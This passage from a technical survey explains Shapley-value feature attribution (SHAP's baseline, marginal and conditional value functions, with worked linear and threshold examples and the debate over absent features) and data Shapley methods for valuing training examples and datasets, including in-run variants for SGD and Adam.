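Let $x$ be the input whose prediction needs explaining, $x_S$ the values of the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ the absent features. The simplest approach is to replace each absent feature with its value in a fixed reference input $b$, called the baseline:

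$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

The choice of baseline affects which features can get credit. A feature that already has its baseline value changes nothing when it is added, so its credit is always 0. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) describe this problem for images in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. If the baseline is an all-black image, no black pixel can count as important, even if the model relies on a dark shape. They discuss the problem for integrated gradients, a related method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

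The marginal version replaces the absent features with values drawn from the data, regardless of the values in $x_S$:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

The marginal version is the average of the baseline version over all the rows of a dataset, with each row used once as the baseline. By additivity, each feature's marginal credit is therefore the average of its baseline credits. Erion and colleagues average integrated gradients over baselines in the same way and call the result expected gradients.

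The conditional version, which is Lundberg and Lee's original definition, draws the absent features only from cases that match the known ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Suppose a model uses a person's height and weight, and only the height, 195 cm, is known. The marginal version of SHAP fills in weights from people of all heights, including children, while the conditional version uses only the weights of people who are 195 cm tall.

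In all three versions, the full coalition has value $f(x)$, the model's prediction, so efficiency doesn't distinguish them. The marginal and conditional versions also give the empty coalition the same value, the average prediction, while the baseline version gives it $f(b)$.

### Credit in a linear model

For a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ in which feature $j$ has the mean $\mu_j$, the marginal value of a coalition is

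$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S}\beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S}\beta_j \mu_j$$

When feature $i$ joins, $\beta_i\mu_i$ becomes $\beta_i x_i$ and everything else stays the same. The marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, and so the credit is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

Concentration in a linear model therefore depends on both the coefficients and the input. A feature whose value equals its mean gets no credit, however large its coefficient. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At $x = (1, 1)$ the credits are 3 and 1, so the first feature has 75% of the credit. At $x = (0.1, 3)$ the credits are 0.3 and 3, so the first feature has only 9%.

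SHAP users often summarise a whole dataset by averaging each feature's absolute credit over all rows. In a linear model, this average equals the feature's absolute coefficient times its average distance from its mean. Suppose a model has two features, and the first has three times the coefficient of the second. The first gets 75% of the credit if both features vary equally, but only 50% if the second varies three times as much. Changing a feature's unit from kilograms to grams has no effect, because it divides the coefficient by 1,000 and multiplies the distances by 1,000.

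The additive game with 71 contributors is also of this type, with coefficients of 30 and 1 and a baseline of zero.

### Correlated features

The marginal credits in the two-feature model are 3 and 1 however closely the features are related. The conditional credits are not. Suppose both features follow a standard normal distribution and have correlation $r$. If one of them is known to be 1, the expected value of the other is $r$. At $x = (1, 1)$ the coalitions have these values:

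$$v(\emptyset) = 0,\quad v(\{1\}) = 3 + r,\quad v(\{2\}) = 1 + 3r,\quad v(\{1,2\}) = 4$$

If feature 1 joins first, it adds $3 + r$ and feature 2 adds the remaining $1 - r$. If feature 2 joins first, it adds $1 + 3r$ and feature 1 adds $3 - 3r$. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = 3 - r, \qquad \phi_2 = 1 + r$$

| Correlation | Marginal credits | Conditional credits | Larger conditional share | Effective number |
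|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 and 1 | 3.5 and 0.5 | 87.5% | 1.3 |
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 75% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 62.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 3 and 1 | 2.1 and 1.9 | 52.5% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 50% | 2.0 |

As $r$ rises from 0 to 1, the top share falls from 75% to 50%, although neither the model nor the input has changed. The reason is easier to see when the Shapley value is written in terms of Harsanyi dividends, as *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) does for feature attribution. A coalition's dividend is what it is worth beyond all the smaller coalitions inside it, and the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the coalition's members. Feature 1 has a dividend of $3 + r$ by itself, and feature 2 has $1 + 3r$, because each also carries information about the other. These add up to $4 + 4r$, so the pair has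 a dividend of $-4r$ to correct for the overlap, and each feature loses $2r$. Feature 2 gains $3r$ from its information about feature 1, while feature 1 gains only $r$ from its information about feature 2, so after the correction feature 1 has $3 - r$ and feature 2 has $1 + r$.

Correlation can also concentrate the credit. With $r = -0.5$, the larger share rises to 87.5%, because knowing only that $x_2 = 1$ suggests a negative $x_1$, which leaves feature 2 with little credit. The effect also depends on the input. At $x = (1, -1)$ with $r = 0.5$, the credits are 4 and −2 instead of the marginal 3 and −1. The first feature's share of the absolute credit falls from 75% to 67%, but both credits grow in magnitude.

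With $r = 1$ the two features are copies of each other, like a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The marginal credits are still 3 and 1, so SHAP need not give redundant features equal credit. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about SHAP in general in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, except when it samples the absent features conditionally. How unequal the credits are depends on how the model uses the copies. When Sengupta and colleagues duplicated one axis of a motion sensor, SHAP gave the original 0.33 and the copy 0.31. Their broader reliability scores for SHAP need more caution, because one of them implies an impossible negative average distance (−0.29) between the explanations from successive versions of a model.

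### When the model applies a threshold

A lender's points system with a cutoff was an earlier example of a voting game. Which features are the voters depends on the baseline. Suppose all features are yes-or-no questions with answers coded as 1 or 0, and the model approves an applicant if the points reach $q$:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_j w_j x_j \ge q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

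Take a baseline with 0 for every feature. A coalition then contributes only the points of those members whose answer is 1:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{j \in S,\ x_j = 1} w_j \ge q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the cutoff is positive and no feature has negative points, this is a weighted voting game in which the players are the features whose answer is 1 and the quota is the cutoff.

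The 71 contributors can be treated as features in a model that approves applicants with at least 51 points. An applicant with all 71 features gets 100 points. The large feature supplies 30% of the points and gets 42% of the credit for the approval, the same share as in the voting game with these numbers.

The list of features that act as voters changes with every applicant because those with the answer 0 drop out, whereas a voting body's list of voters is usually fixed. The total number of points therefore varies, but the cutoff stays at 51.

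| Features the applicant has | Points | Large feature's share of the points | Its share of the credit | Effective number by credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large one and 70 small ones | 100 | 30% | 42% | 5.5 |
| The large one and 50 small ones | 80 | 38% | 59% | 2.9 |
| The large one and 30 small ones | 60 | 50% | 32% | 8.4 |
| The large one and 21 small ones | 51 | 59% | 5% | 22.0 |

The large feature gets a larger share of the credit than of the points for the first two applicants, and a smaller share for the other two. The last applicant only just reaches the cutoff, so losing any one of the 22 features would mean rejection, and all 22 get equal credit. The coefficients and the cutoff are the same for all four applicants, but a bank that compared the explanations for these approvals might conclude that it had used four different models.

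A rejected applicant has no credit to divide under this baseline, because the model outputs 0 for both the baseline and the applicant. Using a baseline of 1 for every feature solves this. The voters are then the features the applicant lacks, and the applicant is rejected when those features take away at least 50 of the 100 points. Their credits are negative and add up to −1.

The marginal version averages the credits from many such games, one for each row of the dataset. For an applicant with all 71 features, each row serves as a baseline that already has some points. The voters are the features that the row lacks, and they need to supply only enough points to bring the row up to the cutoff. Rows that already reach the cutoff give no credit to any feature. The averaged credits therefore depend on how many people in the dataset are close to the cutoff.

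If the credits are for the score before the cutoff, the large feature gets only 30%. Credits for a probability fall between those for the score and those for the result after the cutoff, because a logistic curve is almost straight over a short range and resembles a step when it is steep. With the zero baseline, the large feature's share for the applicant with 100 points is close to 30% when the curve is nearly straight and approaches 42% as the curve steepens around the cutoff.

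Integrated gradients treats the same model differently. Chalasani and colleagues prove that when a prediction is any smooth function of a weighted sum, this method gives credit in proportion to

$$w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

The large feature therefore gets 30% however steep the curve is. Both methods start from the same baseline and satisfy efficiency. The extra 12 percentage points come from adding each feature all at once and in random order, because a feature worth 30 points is more likely than a smaller one to push the total past the cutoff.

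### The dispute over absent features

Several papers from 2020 and 2021 disagreed about which value function is right. The simplest test case is a model that ignores one of its features. Let $f = 3x_1$, with a second feature whose correlation with the first is $r$. At $x = (1, 1)$, the marginal credits are 3 and 0, and the conditional credits are $3 - 1.5r$ and $1.5r$. When $r = 0.8$, the unused feature gets 40% of the conditional credit.

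Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider this a serious flaw, because an unused feature should get nothing. The Shapley value still satisfies the null player axiom, which applies to the value function. In the conditional game, the unused feature is not a null player, since knowing it changes the expected prediction from 0 to $3r$. Sundararajan and Najmi want the axiom to apply to the model itself, and they favour an explicit baseline.

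They also object that the conditional version behaves badly on sparse data. If every person in a dataset has a different income, savings and date of birth, any one of these identifies the person. An average over the matching rows then covers only one row, so every coalition except the empty one is worth the full prediction. Whichever feature joins first gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every feature an equal share, regardless of the model. Avoiding this requires a second model that estimates how the features are related, and its errors affect the credits.

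Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) use causal reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number someone enters into a model. A person's income and savings may influence each other, but typing a different income into a form does not change the savings entered. Setting some inputs therefore leaves the others with their usual distribution, as the marginal version assumes. On this view, the marginal version is the right quantity, although Lundberg and Lee introduced it as an approximation.

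The usual objection to the marginal version is that it gives the model impossible inputs. Sengupta and colleagues give an example from electricity forecasting, where a model may use both the temperature and the heating degree days, which are calculated from the temperature. The marginal version combines a freezing temperature with the heating degree days of a summer afternoon. The training data contains no such combination, so it gives no basis for the model's prediction.

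*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye et al., 2021) shows that marginal credits can be wrong when features are correlated, and can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. Frye and colleagues propose learning the conditional version, either with a generative model that fills in the absent features or with a model that estimates each coalition's value directly. Some members of the same group also proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which instead change the orders in which features join a coalition.

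Suppose two features are readings from thermometers that always show the same temperature. The models $3x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and $4x_2$ then make identical predictions on all real data. The conditional credits are 2 and 2 for every model, but the marginal credits are 3 and 1 for the first, 2 and 2 for the second, and 0 and 4 for the third. Someone who thinks only a model's behaviour on real inputs matters will see the marginal differences as artefacts.

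But the differences matter if the second thermometer breaks. The third model then fails completely, while the first loses only a quarter of its signal. Only the marginal credits reflect this difference. Defenders of the marginal version can also accept that a model may behave strangely on impossible inputs, because that behaviour is still a property of the model.

The strongest case for conditional credit is an audit for discrimination. A lender could remove ethnicity from its model but keep postcode, which may be closely related to it. Ethnicity would then get zero marginal credit but some conditional credit, which would alert the auditor to a proxy. This would not prove that the lender relied on ethnicity, since correlation alone produces the 40% in the example above. The auditor needs both numbers or, better still, a causal account of how postcode and ethnicity are connected.

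Kumar and colleagues (2020) criticise both versions in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The marginal version requires predictions for unrealistic inputs, and the conditional version makes credit depend on which other features are listed. In the model $f = 3x_1$, adding an unused copy of $x_1$ to the list halves the conditional credit of $x_1$ from 3 to 1.5. Fixing either problem requires further assumptions, often causal ones, and they doubt that the resulting numbers serve the purposes people want explanations for. A sum of credits also cannot show which part of a prediction comes from features acting together.

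Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the two versions serve different purposes, so a flaw for one purpose may be what another needs. The marginal version suits someone who wants to know how the model responds to its inputs, and the conditional version suits someone who uses the model to learn about relationships in the data. This argument answers the objection that SHAP has no single correct value function, but not the objection that additive credits hide interactions.

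Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the axioms cannot decide between the marginal and the conditional game, because both satisfy them. Efficiency, symmetry and the other axioms govern how to turn the values of all coalitions into one number per feature, but not how to choose those values. The uniqueness of the Shapley value therefore doesn't support either game. In their view, efficiency is the only axiom that matters much for explaining models, because it ties the credits to the quantity under study.

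They illustrate the problem with $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ and two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$. The conditional credit of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{x_1x_2}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2}\left(x_1 + x_1^2 - x_2 - x_2^2 - 1\right)$$

Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the last term foreign to the model. They prefer a value function based on oblique projections, which separate the effects of dependent features before dividing them. The resulting credits are $x_1 + x_1x_2/2$ and $x_2 + x_1x_2/2$, so each feature gets its own term and half of the joint one.

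The choice makes a large difference at some inputs. At $x = (2, 0)$ with $\rho = 0.5$, the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0.5.

| Value function | Credit of feature 1 | Credit of feature 2 | Sum | Feature 1's share of absolute credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 3.25 | −1.75 | 1.5 | 65% |
| Marginal | 1.75 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 88% |
| Oblique projections | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

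The credits from oblique projections match the formula best, but Il Idrissi and colleagues admit that nobody has formally defined this kind of fidelity. It is also less clear which formula the credits should match when features are copies of each other. For the two thermometers, $3x_1 + x_2$ and $4x_2$ give the same predictions. The credits in the last row also measure something slightly different, because they add up to the whole prediction instead of its difference from the average.

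Il Idrissi and colleagues also claim that no way of averaging can correct a badly chosen value function. One of their own examples suggests that this is too strong. In it, $f = X_1 + X_2$, and a third feature that the model doesn't use has correlation $\rho$ with the first. The quantity to divide is the variance of the predictions, and a coalition is worth the share of it that its members explain. The Shapley values are

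$$\phi_1 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\rho^2}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = \frac{\rho^2}{4}$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the unused feature gets a quarter of the credit, as much as the feature it resembles. Another rule, proportional marginal effects, uses the same information about the coalitions but gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. In this example, changing the averaging rule removes the credit that the value function gave to the unused feature. The averaging rule therefore matters too, though the choice of value function may still be more important.

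### How widely SHAP spreads credit in practice

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, compare SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a method based on logic. They trained XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, on three datasets to detect attacks on mobile networks, and explained 268 correct alerts. For SHAP, they used TreeExplainer and counted the features with positive credit. VoTE-XAI searches for a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the alert whatever values the other features take. It starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time, deleting each one if the guarantee holds without it.

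| Dataset | Features | Features with positive SHAP credit | Features in one minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD (network traffic) | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA (attacks on signalling) | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP (attacks on session control) | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

SHAP gives positive credit to only about a fifth of the features, which is still more than a minimal explanation contains. We can infer little about concentration from these counts, because Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani set no threshold for SHAP. A feature with a credit of 0.001 counts as much as one with a credit of 4. The three largest of 25 credits could make up 30% or 95% of the total, and the count would be the same. The minimal explanations are also short by design, because they leave out every dispensable feature.

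In the lender's model with 71 features, all 71 have positive credit for the applicant with 100 points. A minimal explanation consists of either the large feature and 21 small ones, or 51 small ones. But the effective number is only 5.5, because the large feature has 42% of the credit. Counting the features with positive credit, or those in a minimal explanation, therefore makes the credit here look far less concentrated than it is.

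The two methods also differ in which features they identify as important. All of SHAP's top-ranked features appeared in the minimal explanations, but some features in those explanations were not among SHAP's top-ranked. For one type of port scan, a measure of how far packets had travelled appeared in 97% of the minimal explanations and the total number of bytes in 92%, yet both had an average SHAP credit of about zero. One likely reason is that a logical guarantee must hold even for very rare combinations of values, whereas SHAP averages over cases. A feature that matters only in rare combinations can therefore be logically necessary and still get almost no credit.

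SHAP's credits also varied between alerts of the same type. For one kind of flooding attack, SHAP gave average packet size credits between 1.05 and 8.28. A feature's credit cannot exceed 1 when SHAP divides a probability, so these credits must divide the model's raw score. The final cutoff between alert and no alert therefore does not explain the variation, although the trees contain many smaller thresholds.

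Older studies measured concentration directly and found that it depends strongly on training. In image experiments by Chalasani and colleagues, adversarial training raised the Gini index of DeepSHAP credits. They give a theoretical basis for this result in simple models, proving that adversarial training tends to shrink the coefficients of features whose association with the correct answer is weaker than the permitted disturbance of the input. In a single-layer model, small coefficients mean small credits, so the remaining features get a larger share.

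The results for logistic regression fit this explanation. On a spam dataset, adversarial training raised the average Gini index by 0.17, and a standard penalty on large coefficients raised it by 0.15. On a mushroom dataset, both raised it by 0.06. These figures are for integrated gradients, but the index was almost identical for DeepSHAP. One likely reason the penalty had only a weak effect on the image networks is that a feature's influence there passes through many layers, so no single coefficient determines it.

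Erion and colleagues trained models to concentrate credit by adding a term to the training objective that rewards a high Gini index of the average absolute credits, calculated with expected gradients instead of SHAP. The models predicted whether patients would survive for ten years from 118 medical inputs, using only 100 patients for training and another 100 for tuning. Over 200 repetitions, these models concentrated more of the credit in a few features than models trained with other penalties, and they also predicted survival more accurately. The concentration was expected because the training rewarded it, but the gain in accuracy suggests that relying on a few features helped when there were few patients to learn from. A short list of important features can therefore reflect a preference that the developers built into the model, even if many other medical measurements are related to survival.

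## How data Shapley divides performance among training data (from 2019)

Data Shapley doesn't need substitutes for absent examples, as SHAP does for absent features, because a developer can train the model without them. But the developer has to train a separate model for every coalition of examples, and the coalition's value depends on how the developer trains and tests that model.

Two research groups proposed this use of the Shapley value in early 2019. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, describe a data market they were building with a large American hospital. Patients would submit medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the market needed a fair way to distribute the payments to the patients. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, named the method data Shapley and also used it to find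 harmful training data.

### The utility of a training set

The value function, or utility, has the same form in both papers:

$$v(S) = \text{score}\left(\mathcal{A}(S)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm, $\mathcal{A}(S)$ is the model it produces from the examples in $S$, and the score measures that model's performance, such as its accuracy on a separate test set. An example's credit is its Shapley value in this game.

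Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of a data point depends on the model and the task. A patient's record may have a higher value for a logistic regression than for a neural network, and its value may change if the task changes from predicting whether someone gets heart disease to predicting when.

The zero point of the utility also affects the credit shares. Suppose there are 100 training examples, guessing is right 50% of the time on the test, and the model trained on all the examples is right 90% of the time. If having no model scores 50%, data Shapley divides 40 percentage points among the examples, and an example that gets 12 of them has 30% of the credit. If having no model scores 0, it divides 90 points. The first example to join then also gets the 50 points for guessing, provided that one example is enough to produce a guess. Each example joins first in 1% of the orders, so each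 gains half a point. The example that had 12 points now has 12.5 of 90, or 14%, although the data and the trained models are the same.

Calculating the values exactly would require training a model on every subset of the data. Ghorbani and Zou estimate them by adding examples to the training set in random orders and retraining the model after each addition. Once the score is within a small tolerance of the score for the full dataset, they stop and give the remaining examples in that order no credit. This works because an extra example usually adds less to a large training set than to a small one. For the same reason, an example earns nearly all of its credit in the orders where it joins early.

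### Data with negative value

An example gets negative credit if it lowers performance on average. Ghorbani and Zou tested this by giving some training examples the wrong labels: 600 of 3,000 emails, 100 of 1,000 flower pictures and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing. In all three cases, the mislabelled examples were among those with the lowest values. Someone checking the examples from the lowest value upwards would find the mislabelled ones sooner than with leave-one-out, which scores an example by how much performance drops when only that example is removed from the full dataset.

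Correct data can have a negative value too. In another experiment, a model that detects gender was trained on images that were 21% female and tested on images balanced by gender and skin tone. All the images with negative values showed men, and the most valuable fifth showed women. Women were scarcer in the training set than in the test set, so their images received more credit than their number would suggest. Removing the images with negative values and giving more weight to the valuable ones raised accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5%. With a test set that was 79% male, the same images would probably have had different values.

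### Valuing examples and valuing datasets

A contributor can also be a whole dataset. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon, skin and breast cancer. For colon cancer, Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value. Their explanation is that across all the data, older patients were more likely to get the disease, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. This is only a hypothesis. The colon cancer data covered 3,180 patients, or about 145 per centre, so a real age difference in Nottingham could easily have gone undetected.

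When a data owner counts as a single contributor, its examples always join together, so its value need not equal the sum of their separate values. Suppose the 100 units in the example of 71 contributors are equally good units of data. If each unit counts as a separate contributor, symmetry gives it 1% of the credit, so the large owner's 30 units together get 30%, whatever the utility function. If the owners are the contributors instead, the large owner's credit depends on how performance rises with the amount of data.

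### Any utility of total size is an average of voting games

Let performance depend only on the total amount of data, so that a coalition with $m$ units is worth $f(m)$, and let $f(0) = 0$. One can build this curve from steps. The step at $q$ has height $f(q) - f(q-1)$, and a coalition gets it if it has at least $q$ units:

$$f(m) = \sum_{q=1}^{100}\left[f(q) - f(q-1)\right]\mathbf{1}[m \ge q]$$

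The last factor is 1 if $m \ge q$ and 0 otherwise, which is exactly the value function of a weighted voting game with quota $q$. The Shapley value is linear, so the credit for the whole curve is the sum of the credits for its steps:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{q=1}^{100}\left[f(q) - f(q-1)\right]\phi_i(v_q)$$

Here $v_q$ is the voting game with quota $q$. Dividing by $f(100)$ gives credit shares. If more data never hurts performance, an owner's share is the average of its credit in the voting games, weighted by how much performance rises at each quota.

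The large owner's credit in those games is 1.4% at a quota of 1 or 100 and 42.3% at quotas from 30 to 71. For any utility of this kind, its share must lie between 1.4% and 42.3%. It received 65% in an earlier version of the example because the utility there depended on whether this owner was present as well as on the amount of data.

| Value of a coalition with $m$ units | Where performance rises | Large owner's share | Effective number |
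|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $m$ up to 20 units, then flat | Only at the start | 14.8% | 31.0 |
| $\sqrt{m}$ | Mostly at the start | 24.0% | 15.2 |
| $m$ | Evenly | 30.0% | 10.3 |
| $m^2$ | Increasingly towards the end | 30.0% | 10.3 |
| $m^3$ | Mostly at the end | 27.0% | 12.5 |
| 1 from 51 units, otherwise 0 | Only in the middle | 42.3% | 5.5 |

For the square root, 46% of the rise comes from the first 21 units and 11% from the last 21. At the quotas in these two ranges, the large owner gets less credit than its 30% share of the data. It gets more at the quotas in between, which account for the remaining 43% of the rise.

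Diminishing returns spread credit because the large owner's 30 units arrive together, so most of them add to others already there. If the large owner joins first, it adds $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, which is far less than 30 times the 1 a small owner would add. If it joins last, it adds about 33 times as much as a small owner would in that position, but both amounts are small. Averaged over all positions, the large owner gets 22 times as much credit as a small one.

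Increasing returns do not have the opposite effect. With $m^2$, the large owner's low credit at high quotas exactly offsets its high credit at middle quotas, and every owner gets credit in proportion to its data. With $m^3$, the large owner gets less than its proportional share. Among utilities that depend only on total data size, the large owner gets the most credit under those that rise steeply in the middle, for example when a model is useless below a certain amount of data and barely improves above it.

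### The same data under two utilities

In *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning*, an undergraduate dissertation from the National University of Singapore, Chen (2020) compared two utilities on artificial linear regression data held by seven owners. One was Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the model's parameter. The other was mutual information, which measures how much the data reduce prior uncertainty about that parameter.

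Fisher information adds up across datasets, so three similar records are worth three times as much as one. Mutual information has diminishing returns. With a single parameter, Chen's formulas make it equal to half the logarithm of one plus a multiple of the Fisher information. Comparing the two measures is therefore close to the table's comparison above of a straight line with a flattening curve.

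| Owner | Value by Fisher information | Share | Value by mutual information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.002 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 162 | 1.8% | 1.404 | 12.6% |
| 3 | 500 | 5.5% | 1.613 | 14.5% |
| 4 | 501 | 5.5% | 1.617 | 14.5% |
| 5 | 1,007 | 11.1% | 1.884 | 16.9% |
| 6 | 3,003 | 33.2% | 2.314 | 20.7% |
| 7 | 3,868 | 42.8% | 2.327 | 20.8% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the effective number of owners rises from 3.2 to 5.8. Owner 7 gets 24 times as much credit as owner 2 under the first utility and 1.7 times as much under the second, mutual information. A payment scheme based on these shares would pay owner 2 seven times as much under mutual information as under the first utility, for the same data. The data are artificial and the utilities measure certainty about a parameter, not accuracy, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

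### Many owners of limited size

When every owner holds a small share of the data, the shape of the utility function has much less effect on how credit is divided. By Neyman's theorem, each owner's credit in a voting game is then close to its weight, provided the quota is not too near zero or the total weight. The same is true of an average of such games. But real datasets also differ in content, and Neyman's theorem does not cover those differences.

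One of them comes from Jia and colleagues. They assume a stable learning algorithm, for which removing one of $k$ training examples changes the loss on any test example by at most $C/k$. Averaging over all coalition sizes then limits the difference between the values of any two of $n$ training examples:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j \le 2C\,\frac{1 + \ln(n-1)}{n-1}$$

Jia and colleagues conclude that an equal split is a good approximation for stable algorithms. The absolute error is small, but the credit shares can still be very unequal. With 1,000 examples and $C = 1$, the bound allows two examples' values to differ by up to 0.016. If the total is at most 1, the average value is at most 0.001, so one example could have many times the average credit.

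Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study one owner whose dataset stays fixed as the total number of owners, $I$, grows. Owner $i$ has $n_i$ records. The other owners are drawn independently from one population, where owners have $\bar n$ records on average and at most $n_{\max}$.

The theorem represents every record as a vector of limited length and every dataset as the average of its vectors, $\mu$. The utility is a smooth function $F$ of this average. In a simple case, the utility is the average quality rating of a collection of images. The amount of data has no value of its own in this model, so a coalition with a thousand records is worth the same as one with ten if their averages are equal.

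The derivation has four steps. First, when owner $i$ joins a coalition $S$ with $n_S$ records, the average moves towards the owner's own average:

$$\mu_{S \cup \{i\}} - \mu_S = \frac{n_i}{n_S + n_i}\left(\mu_i - \mu_S\right)$$

Second, because $F$ is smooth, the change in utility is approximately this movement multiplied by the slope of $F$. Third, a large coalition of $k$ other owners resembles the population. It has about $k\bar n$ records, and its average is close to the population average $\mu^\star$. The marginal contribution is therefore about

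$$\frac{n_i}{k\bar n}\,c_i, \qquad c_i = \left\langle \nabla F(\mu^\star),\ \mu_i - \mu^\star \right\rangle$$

The number $c_i$ is the part of the dataset's difference from the population that affects the utility. For the average rating, it is simply how much higher the owner's images are rated than typical ones. Fourth, the Shapley value gives all coalition sizes equal weight, so one adds up these contributions for $k = 1$ to $I-1$ and divides by $I$:

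$$\Theta_i = \frac{n_i c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{H_{I-1}}{I}, \qquad H_{I-1} = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{I-1}$$

The leading term $\Theta_i$ combines the owner's size relative to the average, the usefulness of its difference from the population, and a factor for the number of owners. Because $H_{I-1}$ grows like $\ln I$, the value shrinks like $\ln I / I$ unless $c_i$ is zero. Tamine and colleagues prove that the expected gap between $\Theta_i$ and the exact Shapley value is at most a constant divided by $I$.

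One can also calculate exactly a case in which one owner has 50 images with an average rating of 0.7 and every other owner has 25 images with an average rating of 0.6. The utility is the average rating, with 0 for the empty coalition. Then $n_i/\bar n = 2$ and $c_i = 0.1$.

| Owners | Leading term | Exact value | Share of all credit | Credit relative to another owner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0104 | 0.0144 | 2.4% | 2.4 times |
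| 1,000 | 0.00150 | 0.00190 | 0.32% | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 | 0.000196 | 0.000236 | 0.039% | 3.9 times |

The owner's share of the credit approaches zero, but its advantage over each of the others keeps growing slowly. The approximation also improves slowly, with the leading term rising from 72% of the exact value with 100 owners to 83% with 10,000.

The other owners' images are typical, so their leading terms are zero, yet together these owners get nearly all the credit. Their values are part of the error that the theorem allows. In general, $n_i c_i$ averages to zero over the population because $c_i$ measures a difference from the population average. The leading terms therefore show which owners stand out but little about how the total is divided.

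The theorem also requires a fixed upper limit on the size of the datasets, so it does not cover an owner who keeps a large share of the data while the number of small owners grows. In the example of 71 contributors, the formula gives the large owner $2.04c_i$. The owner's exact value for the average rating is $0.50c_i$, not counting what it gets for joining an empty coalition. The formula's result is about four times the exact value because it treats the 30 units as a small addition to every coalition. If the small owners split their 70% into ever smaller pieces, the exact value approaches about $0.52c_i$, while the formula's result grows without limit.

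Tamine and colleagues tested the leading term in a simulation with up to 3,500 owners. Shapley value estimates from three common methods came closer to this term as the number of owners grew. The simulation used artificial vectors, and its utility was a smooth formula chosen to make the fixed owner's difference from the population matter. They did not train any models, and they say that utilities from complex training procedures may need a different theory.

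### Credit from a single training run

Retraining a large model even a few hundred times takes too much compute. *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, published by Wang, Mittal and colleagues in 2025, avoids retraining by dividing the progress of a single run among the training data. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each training step as a separate game.

At step $t$, the model has parameters $w_t$ and learns from a small batch of examples. A coalition is a subset of the batch, and its value is how much the loss on a validation example would fall if the model learned only from that subset. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where the step is the sum of the examples' gradients times a learning rate $\eta_t$, the credit of example $z$ is approximately

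$$\phi_z \approx \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(w_t, z) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z_{\text{val}})$$

where the sum covers the steps in which $z$ was in the batch. An example gets positive credit if it pushes the parameters in a direction that also helps on the validation example.

In this approximation, an example's credit at one step does not depend on the rest of the batch. Diminishing returns appear only between steps, as the model learns and the gradients shrink. Two equally useful examples can therefore get different credit if one was used earlier in training. The 2019 method removes such differences by averaging over the orders in which examples can be added to the training set. The two methods measure different things, so credit need not be equally concentrated in both.

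Most large models use Adam, an optimiser that scales each step using the history of earlier gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derived a version of the in-run method for Adam. They first estimated data Shapley values by retraining, once with SGD and once with Adam, and found almost no correlation between the two sets (0.06). Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise. Comparing two sets of estimates for the same optimiser would show how much.

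Within a single Adam run, the SGD formula did much better. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects of single Adam steps, although another passage in the paper gives 0.74. The new formula reached 0.999, which shows that it describes individual steps accurately, but not that its scores agree with values from retraining. When training a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the method reduced training speed by 5% and needed almost no extra memory.

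Ding and colleagues also tested whether they could use the scores to identify the source of a text. They had a language model reword a training passage, then ranked about 1,000 training passages by their credit for the reworded version. For light paraphrases, the original's average rank was 7 with the Adam version, 150 with the SGD version and 1.4 with simple word matching. For heavy paraphrases, its average rank was 97 with the Adam version and 170 with word matching.

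### Contributors to image models

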